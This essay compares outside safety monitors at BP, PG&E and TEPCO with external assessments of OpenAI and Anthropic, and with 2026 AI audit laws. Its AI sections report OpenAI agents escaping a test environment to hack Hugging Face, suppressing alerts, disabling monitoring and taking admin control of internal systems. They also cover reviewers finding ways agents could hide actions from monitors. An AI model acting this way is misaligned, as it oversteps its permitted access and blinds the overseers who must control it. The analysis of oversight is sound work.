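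Alsup's figures also leave out gas, the original reason for the probation. Filip found sustained and substantial improvement there. PG&E had pressure-tested 540 miles of pipeline against a goal of 500, and no pipeline explosion had killed or injured a customer since San Bruno. But in 2018 the company had to re-inspect about 47,600 gas leaks because it couldn't be sure that staff had been right to cancel the reports. It promised a special desk to check future cancellations, but the desk still didn't exist the following summer, and PG&E had to review another 8,000. On the whole, gas safety improved even though the monitor lacked the power to stop operations, and some of that improvement had begun before he arrived.

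### The state regulator's own monitor

Probation ended in January 2022. Alsup thought the law probably didn't let him extend it past five years, and prosecutors hadn't asked him to. California's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had prepared for this in 2020, when it approved PG&E's plan for leaving bankruptcy and required an Independent Safety Monitor that would be "functionally equivalent" to Filip.

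The draft of CPUC's *Resolution M-4855* (2021) records the argument over the reviewer's selection and terms. PG&E wanted to run the search with the regulator's staff and put forward three candidates. Consumer advocates wanted the company to have little or no part in the search. PG&E first proposed a two-year term and later a three-year one, with a budget of $2 million to $5 million a year. It also objected to handing over urgent records before its lawyers had checked them for privilege.

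The CPUC set the monitor's term at five years and $5 million a year, as CBS News' *CPUC Sets Terms For PG&E Independent Safety Monitor* reported, and made shareholders pay instead of customers. A 2023 settlement over PG&E's handling of power shut-offs added $7.5 million, according to the CPUC's *Resolution ALJ-445* (2023). The CPUC publishes the monitor's reports, which also cover gas records, one of the subjects of the original conviction. It expects the monitoring to continue through 2027.

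The job went to Filsinger Energy Partners (FEP), an energy consultancy. FEP also monitors PG&E for several counties under a settlement over the Dixie Fire and an earlier fire in Sonoma County. Its *Sonoma Second Annual Compliance Report* (2024) checks PG&E's performance against its settlement commitments and lists deficiencies. Because FEP does both jobs, it has to learn the network only once, but its blind spots affect both reviews and more of its income depends on monitoring PG&E.

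The new monitor reports to a body that can fine PG&E and, as the last of six enforcement steps, revoke its licence. This is a kind of power to stop operations, but 16 million people depend on PG&E for electricity and nobody could replace it quickly. The company knows this, so the threat is much weaker than an order to shut down a single reactor.

### TEPCO's committee and the ban at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

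TEPCO set up its Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee in September 2012, eighteen months after three reactors melted down at Fukushima. The committee was led by Dale Klein, a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. His deputy was Barbara Judge, a former head of the UK's atomic energy authority. TEPCO's chairman was one of the first five members. The committee reported to the board, advised on a reform plan and published its assessments. TEPCO also created an internal safety office that reported to the board.

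The foreign members were willing to embarrass the company. In July 2013, after TEPCO was slow to admit that contaminated water was reaching the sea, Klein publicly told its executives that they didn't appear to know what they were doing. Later assessments mixed praise for progress with complaints about its pace and about communication.

TEPCO was eager to restart Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a seven-reactor plant on Japan's west coast. In September 2020 an employee there borrowed a colleague's identity card and got into a central control room. TEPCO told staff at the NRA, Japan's nuclear regulator, but the NRA's commissioners and the public didn't learn of it until January 2021. The NRA then found that equipment to detect intruders had broken down at many places around the site. At ten of them, the substitute measures had been inadequate for more than 30 days, and people in charge of security had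 known they were inadequate.

The committee had been sitting for eight years by then, and it doesn't seem to have warned publicly about either failure. This is partly excusable because plants keep security arrangements secret and the committee mainly dealt with safety and management. But borrowing a colleague's card and tolerating a broken alarm are failures of culture, which the committee did cover. A panel of eminent people who meet a few times a year probably hears about culture from managers and is unlikely to find a broken sensor on a fence.

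In April 2021, the NRA prohibited TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which amounted to a ban on operation because the company couldn't start a reactor without fuel. The NRA ran its own long series of inspections, reassessed whether TEPCO was fit to operate reactors, and lifted the ban on 27 December 2023. TEPCO then needed the local governor's agreement, which it got in late 2025, and Unit 6 started up in January 2026. The restart never depended on a decision by Klein's committee.

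### How the three arrangements compare

| | BP | PG&E: court's monitor | PG&E: state's monitor | TEPCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Process safety at five US refineries | Gas and ethics, then wildfires as well | Gas and electricity safety | Nuclear reform and safety culture |
| Reported to | BP and the public, then BP's board | A judge | The state regulator | TEPCO's board |
| Duration | 15 months, then five years of annual reports | About four and a half years | Five years | No fixed end |
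| Publication | Report published in full | Letters and final report in court records | Regular public reports | Public assessments |
| Who could act on a bad report | BP's board | The judge, by changing the terms of probation | The regulator, through fines or the licence | TEPCO's board |

All these reviewers published serious criticism, so secrecy can't explain the disappointing results. Whom the reviewers reported to seems to matter more. Filip took his findings to Judge Alsup, who could question PG&E in open court and add conditions. In 2020, Alsup made the company hire at least 30 tree inspectors of its own. Wilson and Klein reported to directors, who could hear their findings without acting on them.

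The monitors at PG&E also counted what crews and inspectors missed. Because Filip's team inspected the same kind of work each year, its counts showed that crews were missing fewer trees, and that inspectors missed more faults on poles in 2021 than in 2019. The Baker Panel had better access to the workforce than Filip reports having, but it ran its survey only once.

### Whether stop power explains the difference

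A company can save money by delaying repairs, but it loses money if a regulator keeps its plant shut until they are done. PG&E had about $3 billion of repairs waiting in 2021. If its capital cost 7% a year, delaying them for another year saved it roughly $210 million, before counting the cost of any fires. TEPCO expected each restarted reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa to improve its profits by about ¥100 billion a year, so it lost money every month that the NRA remained dissatisfied. I think this incentive is the most convincing reason to expect faster repairs under a ban on operating.

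Repairs at Millstone and Davis-Besse mostly held, while BP incurred penalties over Texas City and PG&E had fires. This difference has several possible explanations besides the power to stop operations, and some of them are strong.

The size of a company's operations is one limit on outside review. Sargent & Lundy could examine 15 of a reactor's 88 important systems closely. In 2021 Filip's team inspected about 340 of PG&E's roughly 25,500 miles of distribution line in areas of high fire danger, or 1.3%. Even a monitor with full authority would have struggled to verify repairs across a network that large, and BP's directors had a worldwide company to oversee.

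Comparing these companies by their accidents is misleading because their hazards differ. PG&E's power lines start fires every year, so failed repairs soon become obvious. Serious reactor accidents are rare even at badly run plants, so a decade without one at Millstone is weak evidence that its repairs worked. The same caution applies to PG&E's gas pipelines since the San Bruno explosion. Comparing overdue repairs and repeated findings would be fairer, but nobody has collected those in the same way for all these companies.

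The five companies were also picked for being well documented, so they can't give us a success rate for either kind of review. BP and PG&E are famous because things went wrong afterwards. An advisory panel whose recommendations a company carried out wouldn't attract much attention.

Comparisons within one company avoid some of these problems. At TEPCO, the same plant still had security failures after eight years of advice, but by the end of a ban lasting two years and eight months, the NRA was satisfied that TEPCO had corrected them. The NRA also brought many more inspectors and had a specific fault to pursue, so the ban doesn't explain all of the improvement. At PG&E, switching off dangerous lines prevented fires that were still possible despite the tree-cutting, and people died when the company relaxed its criteria for switching them off. But PG&E's gas business improved while it kept running,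 which shows that the power to stop operations isn't always necessary.

Having the power to stop operations isn't sufficient either. The NRC could have shut Davis-Besse at the end of 2001 but accepted a later date. Alsup could have tried to order the shut-offs but decided against it. Officials are reluctant to use a power that harms many people at once, so narrower versions of it are more valuable. After the Dixie Fire, PG&E set its lines in dangerous areas to cut power automatically within a fraction of a second of a fault. Alsup believed this would have prevented the fire, and PG&E later reported about two-thirds fewer ignitions on those lines in 2022 than in earlier years. The new settings cause sudden local blackouts, but nobody has to decide during a windstorm whether to cut power to a whole county.

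## Outside reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, let outside researchers examine their safety work several times in 2025 and 2026. The companies agreed to nearly all of these reviews voluntarily, either after an incident or alongside a report they had written on their own risks. Most of the reviews didn't begin with a regulator's finding, so nobody outside the company had the job of deciding whether it had fixed the problem.

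### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents escaped a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. California's attorney general later alleged that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

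OpenAI let three researchers investigate: two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that the researchers had two days on site at first. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

METR had described a much larger investigation in a post on 28 July. According to The Decoder, it wanted investigators to find out whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned fixes would deal with the causes. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff, which could take weeks or months. METR also said that a narrower investigation could give the public some basic facts sooner,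 and six days on site was probably enough only for that.

Even the narrower job involved more material than three people could read, so they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents. They admitted in their report that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

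Researchers can partly check for this by rereading a random sample of what the agents dismissed. Suppose they reread 300 passages that an agent had marked as harmless and found no mistakes. By the same arithmetic as for the components at Millstone, the agent could still have been wrong about 1% of the passages it dismissed, or 1,000 in a set of 100,000. Those errors wouldn't much affect an estimate of how many agents joined an attack, but the missed passages could include the one exchange that explains how the attack began.

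OpenAI could also redact the report before publication. Some readers concluded that it should not be called independent, since OpenAI also controlled whether the researchers would get access again. That seems harsh on investigators who were so open about the weaknesses of their method. But OpenAI has since used the report in its own defence, and a company deserves less credit for publishing a report it had the right to redact. When California sued in November, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri counted the publication of independent reports among the steps the company had taken since the break-in, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

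### Three weeks with OpenAI's monitoring system

A second exercise began on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced the break-in. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher for three weeks to look for flaws in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

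The reviewers found several new weaknesses. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, and another might have let coding agents get around security limits. According to the Associated Press' account of California's complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, though possibly through different weaknesses.

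OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it. The researchers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although they had been able to in some earlier evaluations. They said they expected more transparency in future.

Publishing details about the monitors could help someone evade them. Disclosing only that OpenAI had removed three paragraphs about them would avoid that risk and let readers know to trust the summary less.

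OpenAI told the researchers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. Closing a finding requires that the repair be complete, that an outsider check it, and that it last. When the summary came out, only OpenAI's report showed that the repairs were complete, and no outsider had checked them or seen whether they would last. Checking should take much less work here than at a reactor, because the researchers already know how to exploit each weakness and can try again. They would also need to try variations, since a patch may block only the version they reported. The researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, so their results may have little bearing on the system it uses now.

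OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on another, broader assessment of the monitors. That assessment would be the natural time to retest the patches, but they have not yet settled its scope.

### The agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with four organisations to embed assessors in the company. The four were METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research lab; and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI connected the agreements with its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary deal between AI companies and the US government.

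Most of the work concerns alignment, or whether a model does what its developers intend. METR will look at reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good results and may learn to cheat to get them. Apollo will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors.

The fullest account of any one agreement is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo described its own in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted OpenAI's terms at length in his newsletter, thezvi. The four agreements differ a lot:

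| | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | Does training encourage subversion, does it occur in tests or internal use, and could anyone detect it? | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | How can OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs? |
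| Length or extent | One training run in the first phase | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December | Continuing collaboration |
| Access | Saved versions of the model, plus training, test and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
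| Staff interviews | Not in OpenAI's list of access for the run | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers who can provide context | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the work |
| Publication | Findings | Two reports | Report on released models only | Findings as the work progresses |
| What OpenAI can redact | Confidential information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
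| Payment, where stated | METR accepts none from AI developers | – | None, but OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace | – |

Apollo and Transluce can tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions, which improves on the terms of the October summary. Transluce can also ask for more access as it works. OpenAI decides each request, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This gives OpenAI a reason to refuse fewer requests.

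The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal models is a serious limitation. One of the two models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If Transluce found a similar danger in another unreleased model, it could tell OpenAI and a committee of OpenAI's parent foundation, but not Hugging Face or the public.

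The rules on talking to employees are weaker still. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story, reported that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with bad news therefore couldn't approach the assessors without OpenAI knowing who it was. Even the Palisades nuclear plant, whose staff were afraid of retaliation, promised that site staff wouldn't choose the interviewees.

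Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was off for a week. If the logs confirm this, Apollo can publish it, subject to redaction. If there are no logs and OpenAI won't attest to it, Apollo can say only that the company declined an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from employees who misremember or repeat gossip, and Apollo's right to report a refusal is valuable. But the rule also gives management a say in whether Apollo can publish what employees tell it, which may include evidence about management's own conduct.

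OpenAI can refuse to give Apollo information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything just because it might look bad. That promise will be hard to enforce, since almost anything about an unreleased model could count as intellectual property, and Apollo can't easily judge whether OpenAI had a valid reason to withhold a document Apollo hasn't seen.

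Goodfire's job looks more like consulting than review. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work for OpenAI, though he is glad the company is getting the help. He also mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is right, Goodfire isn't desperate for OpenAI's money. But a possible sale at that price would be worth far more than any consulting fee, so Goodfire's owners could lose a lot if they damaged their relationship with OpenAI. Goodfire's findings may be very useful to OpenAI's engineers, but the public should give more weight to the other three assessors.

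### Altman's promise of employee-like access

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators and promised them "employee-like access". Transluce, one of the assessors under the November agreements, says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, which is evidence that the agreements don't deliver what Altman promised.

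METR's first assessment is also narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour that METR had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. In October METR had said that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can tell reviewers what the reviewers are missing.

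Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An assessor could confirm that the alignment tests are excellent without learning whether managers had released a model that failed them. Transluce and OpenAI plan to do a second study of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect release decisions, which would partly answer his objection.

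In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, Apollo Research argued for much more access than it later got. It pointed out that outsiders have usually tested only the finished model, shortly before release, whereas incidents like the Hugging Face break-in arise much earlier. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place a model runs, and testing the model alone can't reveal those. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Apollo concluded that evaluators need the same access as employees, but seven weeks later it accepted the narrower pilot as an ambitious first step. This was defensible, provided the next agreement is broader, because an organisation that insists on full access may get none.

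The sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed. According to Mowshowitz, all three had worked closely on the investigation of the break-in, and OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing them concerned sharing information with outside collaborators. He doesn't claim to know whether the dismissals were justified. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly retract. Mikita Balesni said that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

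Transluce's description of its own access supports the three dismissed employees' main claim, so the claim doesn't depend on their word. That matters because they have an obvious reason to think badly of OpenAI's approach to sharing information, and they may be bitter. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, they could also make other employees more cautious with assessors, because an engineer deciding whether to volunteer a document won't know exactly what is allowed.

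OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they mattered most for the safety claims under review.

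The company also has real security concerns. Reuters reported that AI developers worry about assessors taking secrets to rivals. METR disclosed two security incidents in August, according to its list of updates. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believed they hadn't reached anything sensitive. Such risks justify company laptops and escorts, but they are a weaker reason to let the company choose which employees an assessor meets.

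Mowshowitz's overall judgement seems right. OpenAI did this voluntarily, the partners are mostly credible, and the work is worth doing, but the agreements fall well short of the pledge.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Under Anthropic's main arrangement with METR, Anthropic writes a report arguing that the risk from its models is acceptable, and METR reviews the argument. METR published its first such review in October 2025. It covered sabotage, the danger that a model would secretly work against the people using it.

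In early 2026 METR reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy. METR published its reviews of both versions, with an appendix on how the reviews differed, and said it expected Anthropic to change the public report to match the content of the later version (METR, 2026). At Diablo Canyon, investigators had to use sworn testimony and old copies to reconstruct how a review changed between drafts. Here, readers can compare the two published reviews to see where METR changed its mind, though the reviews don't necessarily record every comment Anthropic made.

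Later that March, a METR researcher finished three weeks of attacks on some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood ran the same kind of exercise at OpenAI in the summer. Both companies had weaknesses in their monitoring that their own staff hadn't found. Anthropic invited METR in before the Hugging Face break-in made the subject urgent.

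Anthropic received its toughest review on 8 May, when METR judged that a section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In that section, Anthropic had considered whether Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that AI systems might speed up the development of better AI systems so much that no one could make them safe in time.

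METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses each major claim in three ways:

- **Information:** whether the report explains its evidence clearly, or leaves out something that would easily have cleared up a doubt.
- **Rigour:** whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether Anthropic is suitably cautious about how strong the evidence is.
- **Agreement:** whether METR itself believes that the evidence strongly supports the claim.

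It makes sense to judge a company's conclusion separately from its argument, because a company can be right for bad reasons. Suppose Anthropic surveyed its researchers and they all said the model couldn't replace them. The conclusion might be true, but the survey would be weak support if it covered only a handful of people or asked a vague question. A reviewer who gave one overall mark would have to decide whether to reward the true conclusion or punish the poor argument.

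METR also relied on evidence that wasn't public, some of which it had received through other work with Anthropic. It didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report. Readers therefore can't always check METR's opinion and have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is better only to the extent that METR is more independent.

Anthropic responded with changes to the section. METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one that took the planned changes into account. As in March, it said it expected the public report to reflect the changes in content, though not necessarily in wording. It promised another review if the final text contained anything that materially affected its opinion. This promise deals with one danger of reviewing a draft, that the company gets a favourable opinion and then publishes something else.

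The changes METR described were to a report. A clearer explanation can reveal a gap in the safeguards but doesn't close it, and the process didn't require Anthropic to hold back a model while the company's argument was inadequate. METR's opinion also came about three months after the date of the report.

Repeated reviews may prove more valuable than any single review. Anthropic wrote another risk report in August 2026, and METR reviewed two sections of it. METR published its review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings on 20 October. On 5 November it published its review of the section on automated research and development, the subject of its May criticism. Anyone can now compare the May and November reviews to see whether Anthropic's argument has improved.

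In September 2026 Anthropic also agreed to let METR investigate incidents involving its models. Its pledge to host embedded evaluators, which Altman matched, goes further than any of this because it promises employee-level access. METR's two autumn reviews don't fulfil that pledge, since checking a report the company has written is much narrower. METR's earlier three-week visit is closer to the pledge, though it covered only part of the monitoring. The terms OpenAI offered in November suggest three tests for Anthropic's version: who chooses which staff the assessors interview, whether the assessors can publish findings about unreleased models, and whether they can investigate questions the company didn't pick.

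### How independent METR is

METR appears in most of these arrangements, so its independence matters for both companies. It refuses payment from AI developers, so a fee can't influence its reviews. It can afford to do this because other funders committed about $71 million in six months, according to its August announcement.

But METR can get access to an unreleased model only from the company that made it. In the earlier formula, B was the business a reviewer would lose by being honest. For METR, B is mostly the chance to do the next study. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so losing access to one company's models would seriously harm an organisation whose purpose is to study them. L is very large too, because METR has little to offer except its reputation, which a false reassurance about a dangerous model could destroy. The balance depends on q, the chance that someone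 would find out, and the secrecy of the evidence keeps q low.

METR has been open about the terms it accepts. It evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, with access to the finished model, a version without some of the usual restrictions, and the model's raw reasoning. In return, it signed a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the published summary, as METR (2026) stated at the top. That gave OpenAI a lot of control over its reviewer, and METR was right to disclose it where readers would see it first. Readers still can't tell from the disclosure what the summary would have contained if OpenAI's approval hadn't been required.

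A different arrangement earlier in the year spread the risk of management control across several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers, including OpenAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR designed the exercise to repeat periodically instead of waiting for a new model, so a company can't avoid scrutiny by keeping its best model for internal use. A company that refused to take part next time would also stand out if its rivals agreed.

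OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. METR's reviews of Anthropic fit this description, as does Apollo's pilot, which tests four specific claims. Checking claims gives a reviewer a clear standard, but the reviewer can miss whatever the company leaves out, as PwC did in its assessments of Facebook. The investigation of the break-in started instead from something that had gone wrong. METR should also have some freedom in its assessment of the large training run, since it sets its own priorities within that run.

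### OpenAI's safety committee and the attorneys general

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also bring the committee any disputes over access or redactions that OpenAI's executives don't resolve. The committee is therefore the main internal check on how OpenAI treats its assessors.

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, when the company made it independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and gave it the power to delay a model's release.

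A dispute over OpenAI's ownership gave the committee a firmer basis. OpenAI began as a non-profit and wanted to convert its business into a for-profit company. The attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could have complicated or blocked the plan. In September 2025, after months of reviewing the plan, they wrote to OpenAI about the deaths of two heavy ChatGPT users and of a person one of them had killed. They said that neither OpenAI nor its industry was where it needed to be on safety, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). But they let OpenAI decide how to make ChatGPT safer.

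The attorneys general allowed the conversion that October in return for several commitments. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the new company and appoints its directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' profits. The committee stays with the foundation and can require safety measures, including stopping a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Kolter sits on the foundation's board. He is not on the company's board but can observe its meetings.

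On paper, OpenAI's committee has more power than BP's board gave its independent expert or TEPCO gave its committee. This power resembles an authority's stop power, but the committee is part of the organisation it oversees, and most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general are therefore important, because they can enforce OpenAI's undertakings from outside.

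The committee's clearest power, stopping a release, also comes late in the life of a model. It would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing. The committee can require other safety measures earlier, but it has to know about a danger first. Transluce's report could help, because the committee will see what Transluce discovers about unreleased models even if the public doesn't.

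### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the day the company announced its four assessors. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety precautions and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also claims that its testing is a public nuisance, which in California means harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

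Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in "only one of 80 known incidents" and blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these incidents may not have been attacks on outsiders. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level control of critical internal systems at the company.

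No court has ruled on any of this. Pusateri responded that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the misbehaviour and would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide standards.

Bonta wants injunctions, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000 in penalties, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court might instead count a violation for every customer who saw a misleading statement, and the total could be enormous.

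The injunctions would probably do more for safety. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reported that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Engadget, IBTimes UK and the Associated Press did not include outside oversight among the remedies they described. Without it, Bonta's office would have to judge from OpenAI's own records whether the monitoring systems worked, or find its own experts. A judge could still appoint someone to check compliance with an injunction, and a settlement could require an outside monitor, as many settlements with American companies have.

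## Which parts of the nuclear model AI developers could adopt

A court-appointed monitor at OpenAI would resemble the outside reviewers at Millstone and Davis-Besse, but California would have to win or settle its lawsuit first. The NRC didn't have to sue because nobody can run an American reactor without its licence. It could keep a plant shut and make an outside review a condition of restart. AI developers need no licence to train or test a model. The state laws of 2026 introduce outside auditors but don't create a regulator that can reject an auditor or keep work halted until a repair is finished.

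### What the new laws require

Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Its yearly audit requirement is the biggest difference from earlier laws in California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that it was removed from the RAISE Act after months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

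The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. The rule covers developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer picks the auditor, but neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer can forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

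The auditor's report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials ask for access to the report, the developer can still redact it. The audit section doesn't require a developer to give them an unredacted report, though legislators may have expected officials to receive some, because another part of the act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests.

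The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act, which mostly means following a safety framework that the developer wrote. The developer can change that framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. PwC worked under a similar limit at Facebook.

Skipping the audit violates the Illinois act, which sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state attorney general can sue for them. At $100 an hour, the two technical reviews at Millstone would have cost about $38 million, so a developer might save money in the first year by paying the penalty instead of commissioning anything as thorough. The act doesn't let anyone halt a training run. From 2027, large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement to operate in Illinois, but the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

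California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to write criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These organizations can accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess. They report to the state annually on their methods and funding, but not on their findings about particular clients. Senator McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have created a state commission to write the audit standards.

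Companies may still want these audits because, under SB 813, a court can consider one as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, if somebody sues over harm from an AI system. That also gives companies a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 nobody can sell or conduct the audits it covers without registering, and the state can remove auditors from the register if they break the rules. Auditors give their report to the client. They can't seek a job with the client while they are working on the audit, but they could start job talks the day after signing the report, because legislators dropped an earlier proposal for a ban lasting 12 months after the audit.

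The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The experts can ask for access to source code. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers concern models on the EU market, so the Commission probably couldn't use them to halt internal testing in California.

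The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the text, which commits each company to internal controls, an internal team to check them, "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government doesn't appoint the auditor and that there is no common test method.

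In December the companies agreed with the White House to hire their external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They would also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January. OpenAI has already linked its November agreements to the Accord, so assessors with quite limited access might satisfy the Accord.

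| | Who picks the reviewer | Who sees the report | Who can halt work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | Nobody |
| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants a review | Not specified | Nobody |
| California AB 1405 | The client, from the state's register | The client | Nobody |
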